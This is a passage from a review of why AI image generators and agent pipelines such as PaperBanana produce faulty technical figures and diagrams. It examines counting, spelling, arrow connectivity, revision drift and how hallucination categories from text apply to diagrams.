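| DDPM, 1,000 steps | 0.64 | 4.99 | 10.75 | 2.39 |

Going from 25 to 100 fast steps reduced counting errors for shapes and objects but increased them for hands. Fu and colleagues suggest that extra steps may amplify local inconsistencies in complicated pictures. A simpler possible explanation is that with more steps, fewer hands were too malformed to count, so more could be counted and found to have the wrong number of fingers. Among the countable hands, the error rate rose only from 15.8% to 16.3%.

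DDPM did best throughout, as the theory about fresh noise predicts. But it also took at least ten times as many steps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the noise.

The researchers found only a weak and inconsistent relationship between wrong counts and two standard measures of image quality. They then generated 5,050 hands with Stable Diffusion 3.5. They counted only hands with six or more fingers as errors, because a real photograph may hide a finger. Changing the number of steps and the method had similar effects in this larger model. This is some of the better evidence that a result from a small model applies to a large one, although it concerns hands rather than diagrams.

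Fu and colleagues also reduced the errors by training a model to draw each hand together with its silhouette. In one setting, wrong counts fell from 15.99% to 9.66%, but the standard quality score got worse. An explicit outline apparently makes the correct structure easier to learn.

### Spelling in newer generators

Most of these small models draw without any request. A current generator has a text encoder, which turns the request into numbers, and has been trained on far more pictures. Both differences could help it coordinate distant parts of an image.

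Spelling has improved much more than the parenthesis and digit tests alone suggest. *Evaluating Reasoning Fidelity in Visual Text Generation* (2026) tested how well image models reproduce passages of text. Two older diffusion models, TextDiffuser-2 and SDXL, often failed even at 64 words, producing unrecognisable characters or unrelated pictures. The examples from GPT and Gemini image models were clear and accurate. Across the models, errors got worse as the text grew longer.

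Part of the improvement may come from better encoding of the request. According to *TextPecker* (2026), a prevailing explanation for bad spelling is that the encoder loses or degrades information about the text. Many encoders divide words into chunks, so the image model may receive "mTORC1" as a few codes that don't spell out its letters. Some developers have switched to encoders that read text character by character or byte by byte. If the encoder is at fault, some misspellings originate before the image model starts removing noise, so local generation bias can't be the whole explanation.

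Other faults arise from how a generator represents the picture. Some generators produce a sequence of tokens, each a code for a small piece of the image, and then decode the tokens into pixels. *Residual Decoder Adapter* (2026) distinguishes two failures in these systems. The component that converts pictures into tokens may assign the wrong tokens to very small characters, which causes errors that later stages can't repair, or the generator may produce tokens for a malformed letter. The first failure is a particular risk for technical images because they often contain subscripts and small axis labels.

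Even recent open models leave out or repeat whole pieces of text. In *Blame Errant Words, Not the Canvas* (2026), baseline versions of Flux reduced a poster's title to one letter and, in another picture, printed the venue line twice. Drawing each letter independently wouldn't produce a correctly spelled line twice. The repeated line is more like the duplicated squares in Aithal and colleagues' experiment, though nobody has shown that the two errors have the same cause.

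### Counts in newer generators

Counting has improved less. *Same Layout, Different Count* (Yue and Vance, 2026) tested five open models by changing the number in a request while keeping the object and the starting noise the same. It measured how often the request for the larger number produced more objects, ignoring ties. A model whose output did not depend on the number would score about 50%.

For requests for two to eight objects, the scores were 80% to 99%. For twelve to twenty-five, FLUX.1-dev scored 47%, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium 57%, FLUX.2 [klein] 73% and Qwen-Image 78%. The last two are newer and use language models as their text encoders, which may be why they did better, but the models differ in many other ways. SDXL, which has an older kind of encoder, also reached 78% when the researchers chose objects that are easy to tell apart.

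In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the encoded request retains information about the number. Yue and Vance could recover the order of large numbers from it, and changing the number altered the picture during the first denoising steps, but didn't shift the count in a consistent direction. Replacing only the fine detail of the starting noise preserved the layout but changed the count about two-thirds as much as changing the requested number did. Like the small models in Han and colleagues' study, this generator seems to settle the coarse arrangement more reliably than the exact count.

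The model is better at drawing large counts when the starting noise already contains a layout of the objects. When Yue and Vance put a noisy grid with the right number of objects into the starting noise, 59% of the pictures had the correct count, compared with 4% when the number appeared only in the request. This suggests that the model has more difficulty turning a number into a set of positions than drawing many objects.

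*DifFRACT* (2026) looked for the signals inside a model that represent numbers. Its experiments asked for five objects while artificially strengthening the signal for a particular number. Strengthening "four" gave about five and a half objects on average, and strengthening "five" gave more than six. Strengthening a larger number always produced more objects, but never the exact amount. The paper's hypothesis is that the signal for each number is too diffuse.

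Commercial systems have the same weakness. Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues (2026) tested five of them in *NumBench*, along with four other models and methods, on requests for 1 to 100 objects. Accuracy fell sharply as the number of objects rose, and all were weak above 50. The researchers propose that objects compete for a limited number of places in the picture, so some collide and merge. Ten objects form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, so collisions should increase much faster than the number of objects. As this account predicts, asking for a grid helped more than asking for other layouts, but the researchers don't claim that collisions are the only cause.

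A diagram may well need twelve layers or sixteen nodes, and the open models were already unreliable in that range.

### Relations and plans

Diffusion models appear to be capable of drawing relations between objects. In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) trained models from scratch to draw two objects in a requested arrangement, and all of them learned to do so almost perfectly. How the models did this depended on the text encoder. When the words had random codes, one part of the network extracted the relation and another extracted the properties of each object. When the text came through a ready-made encoder called T5, the network extracted both from a single word's code, because the encoder had already combined them.

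So when a large generator puts objects in the wrong places, the reason may be its training data or its encoder rather than a fixed limit of diffusion. But the experiment used only two objects and no arrows. A pathway diagram has many elements, and each arrow must start at one, end at another and have the right kind of head. It is still unclear whether the same mechanisms could handle that.

Having a language model plan the content first can fix errors that come from not knowing what to draw. *UReason* (2026) tested eight models that combine language and image generation on requests that required them to deduce what to draw. Without reasoning, they got 4.2% to 8.2% right. Reasoning before drawing improved every model, by 0.4 to 19.2 percentage points. Removing the reasoning from the drawing instructions, and keeping only the final description, raised accuracy again by as much as 44.8 points.

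Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026), in *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, tested what the written plan contributes by replacing it with other texts while keeping the image model and starting noise fixed. On requests that describe something without naming it, one model, BAGEL, scored 0.87 out of 2 without a plan. Its own plan, about 131 words long, added 0.40. A 30-word description from an unrelated language model added 0.34, while irrelevant text about as long as BAGEL's plan added nothing. Plans made no measurable difference where the image model already drew the right thing.

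Most of the benefit therefore came from identifying the subject correctly. When BAGEL wrote down only its own name for the subject, the gain was 0.33 if the name was right and 0.05 if it was wrong. For the request "a bird embodying French heritage", its reasoning led to a spaniel in a palace.

Xu and colleagues also changed individual details in the plans of three systems, but only the colour changes reliably appeared in the images. Putting the same details directly into the request didn't help, so the limit was in the image model rather than the planning. Counting improved the least, although it had the most room to improve.

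In one of the three systems, the text encoder read only the first 77 tokens, or word pieces, of the plan. When tests cut the plan at that point, 272 of 286 pictures were byte-for-byte identical to those made from the full plan. A planner could therefore list every relation in a pathway correctly, and the image model would still not receive the later ones.

These were open models, and the best commercial generators may follow plans more closely. Some developers are also trying to make pictures match their plans better. *Unified Thinker* (2026), for example, trains a separate planning model partly on the quality of the resulting pictures. Even then, a system that later restyles or edits the figure can introduce more errors.

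## Where do errors enter when a system turns a paper into a figure?

PaperBanana divides the drawing of a figure among five agents, each a model with instructions for one job. Four run on Gemini-3-Pro, a Google VLM, and one runs on Nano Banana Pro, the image generator that Google also calls Gemini 3 Pro Image. Each handover between agents can lose a detail or add one. Zhu and colleagues published the description that the image model used to draw their paper's overview diagram, so readers can trace most of that figure's path from text to picture.

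### From the paper to a description

The *Retriever* looks for ten published diagrams as examples. It compares the new figure's method text and caption with those of the candidates, without looking at their pictures, and is instructed to put a similar kind of diagram ahead of a similar topic. The Retriever adds nothing to the figure directly, but unsuitable examples could mislead the next agent, for instance into treating a method with a loop as a straight sequence of steps. Zhu and colleagues report no such case.

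The *Planner* reads the method section, the caption and the examples, then writes a detailed description of the figure. Anything the description omits is hard to recover because the image model does not receive the paper. For example, the description of the overview diagram includes an arrow that runs from the inputs straight to the Planner, bypassing the Retriever. If the sentence describing that arrow were missing, the image model could leave the arrow out, and a reader would conclude that the Planner works only from the examples, not the method section.

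The *Stylist* rewrites the description to make the figure look like a diagram from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It follows a style guide that Gemini-3-Pro compiled from published diagrams, and its instructions forbid changes to content. But style and content are hard to separate in a diagram. According to the guide, a dashed line usually marks a secondary flow, and a snowflake or padlock marks a component that training leaves unchanged. If the Stylist adds a snowflake for decoration, it therefore changes how the figure represents the method.

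In the overview diagram's description, the Stylist receives two inputs, the Planner's draft and a style guide. This matches the formula in the paper's method section, but the published prompt also supplies the method section and caption of the paper that needs the figure. The diagram is therefore faithful to its source but slightly incomplete as an account of the software, and comparing it with the method section would not reveal the omission.

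### From the description to a picture

The *Visualizer* sends the description to the image model, which may misspell a label or misplace an arrow even if the description is perfect. The *Critic* then compares the picture with the method section and caption, and rewrites the description to correct any faults it finds. The Visualizer redraws the figure, and the cycle runs for three rounds.

The Critic can change the picture only by revising its description. In each round the image model receives the revised description without the previous picture, so it redraws everything, including the parts that were right. If the description was already correct and the image model drew it wrongly, the Critic can only rephrase the description, which may not fix the error.

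The Critic can also change the content. Its instructions are to replace incorrect example formulas with correct ones, which may add material that isn't in the paper, and to delete legends that explain colour coding, on the grounds that these are usually redundant. If nothing else in the figure explains the colours, deleting the legend removes information that readers need.

For the figures in their own paper, Zhu and colleagues generated several candidates and picked the best by hand, a step that the five agents don't perform. They recommend that users do the same.

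### What each agent adds and loses

To measure what the agents contribute, Zhu and colleagues ran versions of the system with some agents removed. Gemini-3-Pro, this time as a VLM judge, compared each generated diagram with the one the paper's authors had drawn. A win for the generated diagram scored 100, a tie 50 and a loss 0, so an average of 50 means the system did as well as people. The scores are not percentages of correct figures.

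| Agents in use | Faithfulness | Conciseness | Readability | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner and Visualizer | 41.9 | 58.6 | 43.1 | 62.9 |
| Retriever added | 39.2 | 61.7 | 47.9 | 67.4 |
| Stylist added | 30.7 | 79.2 | 47.0 | 72.1 |
| One Critic round added | 38.3 | 75.2 | 50.6 | 68.9 |
| Three Critic rounds | 45.8 | 80.7 | 51.4 | 72.1 |

Adding the Stylist improved conciseness and aesthetics but lowered faithfulness from 39.2 to 30.7. Zhu and colleagues explain that polishing sometimes omits technical details, so the instruction to preserve content evidently wasn't enough. Three rounds with the Critic then raised faithfulness to 45.8.

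The experiment included no version with the Critic but without the Stylist, so it doesn't establish that the Critic restores what the Stylist drops. The Critic may have corrected other faults, and a system with a Critic but no Stylist might have been even more faithful. For anyone who values accuracy over appearance, testing that system is the most important comparison missing from the study.

The Retriever had little effect on faithfulness. The faithfulness score was 37.3 with ten randomly chosen examples and 39.2 with carefully selected ones, which suggests that the examples mainly teach general conventions of layout and style. Without any examples, the Planner wrote exhaustive descriptions, which probably explains why this version was the least concise but scored slightly higher on faithfulness.

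Nano Banana Pro alone, working directly from the paper's text, scored 43.0 for faithfulness. The complete system scored only 2.8 points higher, and with 292 diagrams a gap that small could be chance. It gained 37.2 points in conciseness. The model that judged the figures also ran four of the agents, and its judgments of faithfulness agreed only moderately with those of two researchers. On this evidence, the agents make figures much more concise, but it's unclear whether they make them more accurate.

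### Arrows that the Critic misses

The most common errors in PaperBanana's finished diagrams are connectivity errors. Zhu and colleagues found arrows with misplaced ends, arrows pointing the wrong way, and redundant connections. They show three examples but don't count how often each error occurs. Their preliminary analysis suggests that the Critic often misses these errors, and they suspect the underlying VLM can't reliably see such fine detail.

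The Critic's instructions may also contribute. They include items on spelling, example formulas, captions and legends, but nothing about tracing each arrow from end to end. A general request to keep the diagram faithful leaves the Critic to decide what to inspect. Nobody has reported testing whether a more specific instruction would help PaperBanana, and it wouldn't help much if the VLM can't detect where the arrows end.

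Rewriting the description may also fail to fix some errors. If the image model is given "An arrow runs from A to B" but draws the arrow to C, a Critic that detects the error can hardly make the description clearer.

### Errors in code

For plots, the Visualizer writes Matplotlib code instead of calling an image model. The code follows the Planner's description, which must list every data point. If the Planner copies a number wrongly, the plot shows the wrong value unless the Critic, which has the original data, catches the mistake. If the code fails to run, the Critic is instructed to simplify the description, which could also lose data.

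When Zhu and colleagues tried an image model instead, it did better on readability and aesthetics but worse on faithfulness and conciseness. It made up numbers and repeated elements in dense plots, so the researchers suggest using image generation for sparse plots and code for dense ones.

That division is weak because it has no threshold for how many data points make a plot dense, and an image model gives no warning when a plot becomes too complex for it. Code handles a simple plot easily and leaves a record of every number, so an image model is hard to justify unless appearance matters a great deal. Kong and colleagues likewise consider standard result plots comparatively manageable because structured data and runnable code can support them. Method diagrams are harder because they also need the right spatial organisation and flow of information.

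Code doesn't guarantee a correct diagram either. In *Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation*, Rahmanian, Khomh and colleagues (2026) studied class diagrams, which are plans for software. Boxes represent kinds of thing, such as customers and orders, and lines show how they relate, often with numbers for how many of one can belong to another. A language model received a written description of the software, reasoned about it, and wrote the diagram in PlantUML, a text format that a program turns into a picture. The researchers compared the description, the reasoning and the code to find where each error first appeared.

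Errors appeared at every stage. In one case, the model's reasoning added a supplier that the description of a film shop did not mention. In another, the reasoning included an account with a number and a balance, but the code included only the balance. In a third, the reasoning allowed many order lines to refer to one type of product, but the code allowed only one line.

The most common source of errors depended on the model. In 60 runs of DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model, 48.2% of the errors were mismatches between the reasoning and the code. In 20 runs of the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 5.8% were. Based on the paper's numbers, these mismatches fell from about 3.4 per run to 0.3, while departures from the written description rose from about 2.2 per run to 3. The newer model therefore mostly followed its own plans, including the mistaken ones. Some of the counted errors never reached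 the finished diagram because they were faults in reasoning that the code left out.

Checking code against a plan can't reveal that the plan is wrong. Rahmanian and colleagues later tested three smaller models on 13 diagrams. Adding rules to the request, such as requiring a quotation from the description to justify every box, raised the average F1 score by 4.0 points. A further review of the code against the reasoning changed each model's score by about a point, lowering it for two and raising it for one.

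Relations were the least accurate part of the diagrams for every model, with or without the extra rules. PlantUML attaches each line to the boxes named in the code, so a line can't miss its box by a few pixels. Part of the difficulty is therefore working out from the text what connects to what. Connectivity errors can't be fully explained by a Critic missing mistakes in the image or an image model drawing lines inaccurately.

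### What revision does

Authors rarely accept a first draft. To measure what happens when they ask for changes, Wu and colleagues built a simulated author with a list of requirements for each diagram, based on the human-drawn original. At each turn, a Gemini model identifies a requirement that the current draft doesn't meet and writes a plain-language request for it.

The table shows the results of up to five such requests, all starting from the same PaperBanana drafts. Nano Banana Pro edits the latest picture. PaperBanana-DirectRefine rewrites the description and redraws the figure. PaperBanana-Interact, the researchers' proposed system, also rewrites the description, but its critic checks each new version against the paper and all requests so far, for up to ten rounds per turn.

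| Method of revision | Quality | Requirements met | Satisfied requests later undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first draft) | 50.3 | 25.2% | n/a |
| Nano Banana Pro | 19.0 | 45.2% | 19.0% |
| PaperBanana-DirectRefine | 47.1 | 52.6% | 18.8% |
| PaperBanana-Interact | 61.2 | 58.0% | 12.6% |

Nano Banana Pro made many of the requested edits but left the figures much worse overall. Wu and colleagues call this *quality drift*, and their examples include distorted shapes and sudden changes in appearance. Damage can build up because each edit starts from the previous picture.

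The quality score combines faithfulness, conciseness, readability and aesthetics, so a fall from 50.3 to 19.0 doesn't mean that factual errors rose by the same proportion. A figure can lose to the human drawing because it is cluttered, even if every arrow is right. When the simulated author made three requests at a time, Nano Banana Pro's scores fell on all four measures, while DirectRefine's fell mostly on conciseness and readability.

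*Forgetting* occurs when a system satisfies a request and a later revision undoes the change. In one example, the user asked for the prefix "U-Net:" on two labels. DirectRefine added it, then removed it while restyling the same boxes. Across all tests of the baseline systems, later revisions undid 14% to 23% of satisfied requests. An author who checked the labels after the first revision would have to check them again after the last.

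PaperBanana-Interact reduced forgetting but didn't eliminate it. Repeated checking seems important, because limiting the system to one round per turn lowered its quality score from 61.2 to 43.5, below that of the unrevised draft. The same Gemini model was both its critic and the judge, which may have biased the scores in its favour. One of the researchers compared 150 sets of figures without knowing which system had made them, and preferred PaperBanana-Interact to DirectRefine in 76.7% of cases and to Nano Banana Pro in 81.3%.

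Wu et al. also asked 14 colleagues who had written papers to revise figures for their own research with DirectRefine. Average satisfaction rose from 3.2 to 4.2 out of 5, and 12 people rated the final figure higher than the first draft. Yet in 11 of the 14 sessions, at least one revision introduced a new problem, and four participants reported reduced factual faithfulness. At least two of those four still rated the final figure higher, perhaps because later revisions fixed the error or because they valued the other improvements more.

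Nine participants reported that the first draft had changed or shaped their ideas about how to present the method. This can be useful, since a draft often helps people decide what they want. But it also makes checking harder, because an author may judge the figure against an idea they got from it.

### Keeping the figure editable

If the final figure is made of pixels, correcting one arrow means painting over it or asking a model for a new version. Several systems try to give authors a figure they can edit by hand.

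AutoFigure first builds an SVG layout and improves it with a critic's help, according to *The Agentic Scientist* (2026), a paper on coding agents for research. An image model then draws the final figure from a text prompt based on the layout, so it can undo a connection that the critic approved. *LiveFigure* (2026) adds that AutoFigure recognises the labels in the picture and reinserts them as editable text, but leaves the other elements as pixels. An author can then easily correct a misspelled label, but not a misplaced arrow.

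AutoFigure-Edit, a companion system, converts the finished picture into SVG. Software marks areas that are hard to draw as shapes, such as photographs and dense plots. A language model writes SVG code for the surrounding arrows, frames and labels, and the software puts the original image of each marked area back in place. Authors can then move the arrows, but even an accurate conversion reproduces any wrong arrows in the picture.

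Tracing can introduce errors of its own. In *SciDiagramEdit*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used the same method to prepare figures for their research and had to discard some because the SVG version looked noticeably different from the original. In their system, an agent edits the SVG code directly by writing small programs that change particular elements, and it can render the result and check its geometry. In principle, this leaves the rest of the figure unchanged, which should reduce both drift and forgetting.

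To test the agent, Sun and colleagues collected 364 pairs of figures from successive versions of research papers and wrote an instruction for each change. A vision-language model then answered a checklist of questions about the edited figures. The agent scored 93.2%, compared with 88.2% for OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, which redraws the whole picture. Language models that rewrote the entire SVG file in one pass scored between 82.3% and 84.4%. In one example, GPT-Image-2 produced a clean figure but drew a curved arrow to the wrong panel. The one-pass models connected the arrow correctly but ran it through a label, and the agent avoided both faults.

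These results are encouraging for editing in general but are weaker evidence about arrows. Only 4.2% of the requested changes involved rerouting a connection, the rarest kind of edit in the collection. The test also excluded figures that didn't trace well, which probably made it easier for systems that edit SVG. When a judge compared the results with the authors' own revisions, GPT-Image-2 did slightly better than the agent at following instructions.

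Other designs avoid tracing by producing an editable file from the start. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Figures as Programs*, divide a figure into regions and write a short SVG program for each. *LiveFigure* generates PowerPoint files, and *SciFig* produces diagrams that standard drawing tools can open. *CRAFTER* (2026) instead keeps the image model and converts its output to SVG. *The Agentic Scientist* criticises this line of work because a model still decides where everything goes, and the systems check the geometry only afterwards, visually or with simple overlap tests. An overlap test won't detect an arrow that connects the wrong two boxes without overlapping anything.

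## How do these errors differ from hallucination in text?

Language researchers borrowed the word "hallucination" from work on images, where it originally described something useful. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, note that computer vision researchers first used it for filling in plausible detail, for example when enlarging a small photograph. Translation researchers later applied it to machine translations unrelated to the original sentence, according to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), and others extended it to summaries.

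The categories researchers developed for hallucination in text mostly apply to diagrams too, but several features of drawings seem to make errors harder to avoid, find or fix. Some of these features are inherent to drawing, and others come from how current generators draw.

### Contradicting the source and adding to it

In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had people check one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC news articles. They divided the unsupported content into two kinds. An *intrinsic* hallucination misrepresents material in the source. For example, one article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and named Sadiq Khan as his likely main rival, but a summary called Khan a "former London mayor". An *extrinsic* hallucination adds material the source doesn't contain, such as a summary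 that renamed Goldsmith "Nigel".

Extrinsic hallucinations can be true. One summary correctly dated the election to 2016, although the article didn't mention the year. But more than 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in the study were wrong. The systems it tested are long out of date, but the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations is still standard.

Ji and colleagues define the two terms slightly differently. For them, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one is neither supported nor contradicted by it. If the source gives 2019 as the year the first Ebola vaccine was approved and the summary gives 2021, the error is intrinsic under both definitions. But the article about Goldsmith doesn't mention whether Khan had been mayor, so that error is intrinsic for Maynez and colleagues and extrinsic for Ji and colleagues.

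This disagreement matters more for diagrams because generators can easily draw a new connection between familiar elements. The table applies both definitions to errors from earlier examples.

| Error in the diagram | Maynez and colleagues | Ji and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| PTEN activates PIP3, although the source has PTEN inhibiting the signal | Intrinsic | Intrinsic |
| An extra arrow joins AKT to S6K1, both of which the source mentions | Intrinsic | Extrinsic |
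| A "verifier" box appears, although the source mentions no verification | Extrinsic | Extrinsic |
| The arrow from mTORC1 to S6K1 is missing | Neither | Neither |

For diagrams, the 2020 definition is more useful because it separates errors by how a checker can find them. A checker who searched the source for every label would catch the verifier box, but would find nothing wrong with AKT or S6K1 because both labels appear in the source.

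Neither definition covers omissions, although they were the most common fault in Yuan and colleagues' study of overview figures. Logacheva, Hellas and colleagues (2026) counted them in *In-Context Learning for Diagram Code Generation*. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, wrote code for 150 diagrams based on 25 educational texts. Depending on the model and the prompt, between 28% and 68% of the diagrams omitted or added information, and between 4% and 20% contained a factual error. A diagram with one small omission counted the same as one with many, so these figures don't measure how bad the diagrams were.

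Logacheva and colleagues also use "extrinsic" for conflicts with factual knowledge, and *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) uses it for information that isn't grounded in a model's training data. Because "extrinsic" has so many meanings, "unfaithful" and "false" are safer words for describing a figure.

### What a drawing has to settle

The word "triangle" covers every kind of triangle, but a drawn triangle must have particular sides and angles. Stenning and Oberlander (1992), in *Implementing Logics in Diagrams*, take this example from the philosopher George Berkeley and call the property behind it *specificity*. In the strictest case, each diagram fits exactly one possible situation, while a sentence can fit many.

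An image generator has to add details that its source doesn't specify. In *Hallucination as an Upper Bound*, Kasaei and Rohban (2025) propose calling such unrequested content hallucination, even if it's plausible. In one of their examples, a request for "a man and a dog" produces a man walking the dog on a leash, which implies that he controls it. They argue that testing whether a picture contains everything requested doesn't detect these additions.

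Their definition is too broad for technical images, because any picture of a doctor must show some kind of clothing. But the leash example has a counterpart in biology. If a generator draws two proteins touching, readers may conclude that they bind, even if the source only mentions that both are in the cell.

Sometimes even a perfect drawing adds a claim. Suppose that any three of four pathways have a protein in common, but no protein belongs to all four. A sentence can state this easily, but a diagram with a circle for each pathway and overlaps for shared proteins cannot show it correctly. By Helly's theorem in geometry, if every three circles have a region in common, all four do too, so the diagram falsely shows a protein common to all four pathways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Diagrams and Diagrammatical Reasoning* (2001) uses this theorem to show how circle diagrams can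 lead people to incorrect conclusions.

Conventions can remove some of these unwanted claims. In 1881 the logician John Venn complained that the circle diagrams of his day showed how classes are actually related and could not represent "imperfect knowledge". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he instead drew overlapping circles without specifying what was in each region, then shaded the regions known to be empty. Shading the centre of the pathway diagram would likewise remove the false claim. Charles Peirce later added a line that means "or", so one diagram could represent two alternatives.

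This reduced clarity because readers had to learn more symbols and could take in less at a glance. Stenning and Oberlander's later article, *A Cognitive Theory of Graphical and Linguistic Reasoning* (1995), proposes that graphics are easier to process because they limit abstraction. A diagram that left as much unspecified as a paragraph would lose some of that advantage.

In practice, almost every kind of diagram leaves something unspecified, as Stenning and Oberlander concede, and modern schematics depend on this. Engineers don't expect a plain box marked "encoder" to show how many layers the encoder has.

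### "A may influence B"

A sentence in a paper such as "A may influence B" gives a direction, from A to B, but leaves open whether the influence exists, whether A increases or decreases B, and whether anything acts between them. The table shows how several drawings show the first two of these open points.

| Version | Is the influence certain? | What kind of influence? |
|---|---|---|
| The original sentence | No | Unspecified |
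| Plain arrow | Apparently yes | Activation, to many biologists |
| Dashed arrow without a legend | Unclear | Unclear |
| Dashed arrow with the legend "possible influence" | No | Unspecified |
| Arrow labelled "may influence" | No | Unspecified |

The plain arrow presents a possibility as a finding, and in a biological figure it may also present an unspecified influence as activation. It can also suggest that the effect is direct. If no other arrow reaches B, some readers will conclude that only A affects it, which few would infer from the sentence.

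If the source text is "A may influence B", an image generator can lose the uncertainty by drawing a plain arrow from A to B. A language model can make the same mistake by summarising the sentence as "A influences B". The error is easier to notice in text, because a reader who compares the two sentences can see that "may" is missing, while a plain arrow doesn't look incomplete.

Drawings can express doubt with marks such as dashed lines and question marks, but the meanings of these marks are less settled than those of "may" or "possibly". A dashed line can mark a hypothesis, an indirect effect or, in the style guide that PaperBanana uses, a secondary flow. The reliable versions in the table work because they include words.

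A model can express doubt more easily in text than in an image, but it may not do so. In *Artificial Phantasia* (2025), people and language models followed instructions to imagine an object and then reported what it was. People gave some form of "I don't know" 54 times, and the language models never did.

Declining to answer is also harder with images. A language model can abstain by changing the wording of its reply. As *Visual Abstention in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) points out, a model asked for an impossible edit has to act on its judgment and stop the image from being made. If it recognises the problem but draws anyway, the user gets a finished picture. This difference depends on how developers build the system, since a chatbot that controls an image generator can reply that the source doesn't contain enough information.

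### Finding and checking the claims

A sentence conveys relations through words and their order, whereas a diagram can convey them through position, containment and connecting lines. To check a pixel image, someone must first work out where each arrow starts and ends and what its head means. That step can introduce errors, as it can in DiagramEval's automatic comparison of arrows.

This step is much easier when a diagram is rendered from code, because the relations in it are already written as text. For a separate set of 600 diagrams, Logacheva and colleagues had a language model extract the labels and connections from the code without looking at the pictures.

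Some claims in text are unusually easy to check. In *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Boudourides (2026) asked GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, for details of 50 publications, including each one's DOI, a unique identifier that anyone can look up online. The model supplied 12 DOIs, all wrong. Eight led nowhere, which is obvious to anyone who looks them up, and four led to other works, which is clear from those works' titles.

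Neither an invented arrow nor an invented sentence such as "The Planner sends its draft to the Retriever" has an identifier to look up. Once a checker has put the arrow into words, verifying it takes the same work as verifying the sentence. The checker can use reference works to verify a well-known relation, such as AKT activating mTORC1, but has to read the paper if the relation belongs to a new method. The contrast with citations therefore depends mostly on whether a claim has an identifier, and only partly on whether it appears in text or in an image.

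Text can also get relations wrong while looking well organised. Boudourides calls this *structural hallucination*, a mismatch between the relations in generated material and those in a documented source. He had the same model fill in biographical records for 1,527 philosophers, including who had influenced them. Of the 424 influences it named, 380 (89.6%) appeared in neither Wikidata nor DBpedia, two large public databases.

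That percentage almost certainly overstates how many of the influences were false. For the philosopher Carl Stumpf, Wikidata listed Bernard Bolzano as an influence and the model named Franz Brentano. Brentano was Stumpf's teacher, so the model's answer is reasonable and the database is incomplete. For Kuno Fischer, the model named Hegel and Kant, and Wikidata had nothing to compare them with.

The study is also weak evidence that relations are especially difficult for language models. About 80% of the birthplaces and 73% of the birth dates matched neither database, so the model did badly on simple facts too. The study tested only one small model answering from memory, and a model with access to a search engine might do far better. Still, the model's failures show that wrong connections occur in text as well as in pictures.

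### Correcting one error

An author can usually fix a wrong word without changing the rest of the page, but an image model asked to correct a figure may also alter parts that were already right. This is how systems undo earlier corrections.

A local change to text can still cause a new error. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) describes software that replaced unsupported names in summaries with names from the source. When it chose the wrong name, it replaced an extrinsic hallucination with an intrinsic one. Some unsupported names had no correct replacement in the source, so the whole claim needed rewriting. Similarly, changing "mTJRC1" to "mTORC1" doesn't help if the box shouldn't be in the figure.

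Code makes it possible again to change one thing at a time, but a model may not do this well. Logacheva and colleagues showed GPT-4o and o3 their own rendered diagrams and asked them to fix any layout problems, but the models often added new ones. GPT-4o failed on 84% of its diagrams with one type of prompt, and o3's worst failure rate was 52%.

### Differences of kind and of degree

One way to identify differences of kind between images and text is to imagine a generator that never makes a mistake. It would still have to choose a shape for its triangle, and its four circles would still overlap in the middle, so specificity is a difference of kind, at least within a fixed set of drawing conventions. The use of space to convey relations is another, because somebody would still have to put an arrow into words before comparing it with a sentence.

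The other differences are of degree. Drawings can express doubt, though less precisely than sentences, and systems that draw can decline to draw. Many written claims are as hard to look up as an arrow in a diagram. Figures are hard to repair mainly because they are stored as pixels and regenerated as a whole. An author who keeps the figure as code can find and correct errors with much of the convenience of text, but still has to decide what the drawing should leave open and whether readers will understand that it does.

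## How often are generated technical images wrong?

The main test of PaperBanana's method diagrams doesn't produce an error rate. Zhu and colleagues built PaperBananaBench to compare generated diagrams with the ones that papers' authors drew, so a high score shows that a system's diagrams compare well with human ones, which may have faults themselves. Other tests come closer to counting errors, but they differ in what they count.

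### Method diagrams

Zhu and colleagues randomly chose 2,000 of the 5,275 papers at NeurIPS 2025, and 1,359 of these had a method diagram. They kept only the 610 diagrams that were between 1.5 and 2.5 times as wide as they were tall, partly because image generators could not produce anything wider. Annotators then corrected the extracted text and removed diagrams that looked too simple, cluttered or abstract, which left 584. Half of these became examples for PaperBanana's Retriever, and the other 292 became test cases. The test therefore covers wide, fairly well-made diagrams from a single AI conference.

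The table shows results from January 2026. A win over the human diagram scores 100, a tie 50 and a loss 0, as in the tests of PaperBanana's agents. Paper2Any is another system that draws figures from papers.

| System | Faithfulness | Readability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 4.5 | 30.0 | 11.5 |
| Paper2Any with Nano Banana Pro | 6.5 | 20.5 | 8.5 |
| PaperBanana with GPT-Image-1.5 | 16.0 | 33.0 | 19.0 |
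| Nano Banana Pro | 43.0 | 38.5 | 43.2 |
| PaperBanana with Nano Banana Pro | 45.8 | 51.4 | 60.2 |

These scores aren't percentages of correct figures, because a diagram with one small error can lose to a perfect human drawing and score 0, while one with several errors can beat a worse human drawing and score 100. Different mixes of wins and ties can also produce the same average, so PaperBanana could have scored 45.8 for faithfulness while losing anywhere from 8% to 54% of its comparisons. GPT-Image-1.5 scored so low that it must have lost at least 91%, because even if all its points came from ties, it tied in only 9% of comparisons.

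The overall score measures accuracy even less directly. Faithfulness and readability count first, but if the generated and human diagrams each win one of them, conciseness and aesthetics decide the result. A generated diagram can therefore be less faithful than the human one and still win overall because it is clearer, more concise and more attractive. This helps explain how PaperBanana could score above the human level overall but below it on faithfulness.

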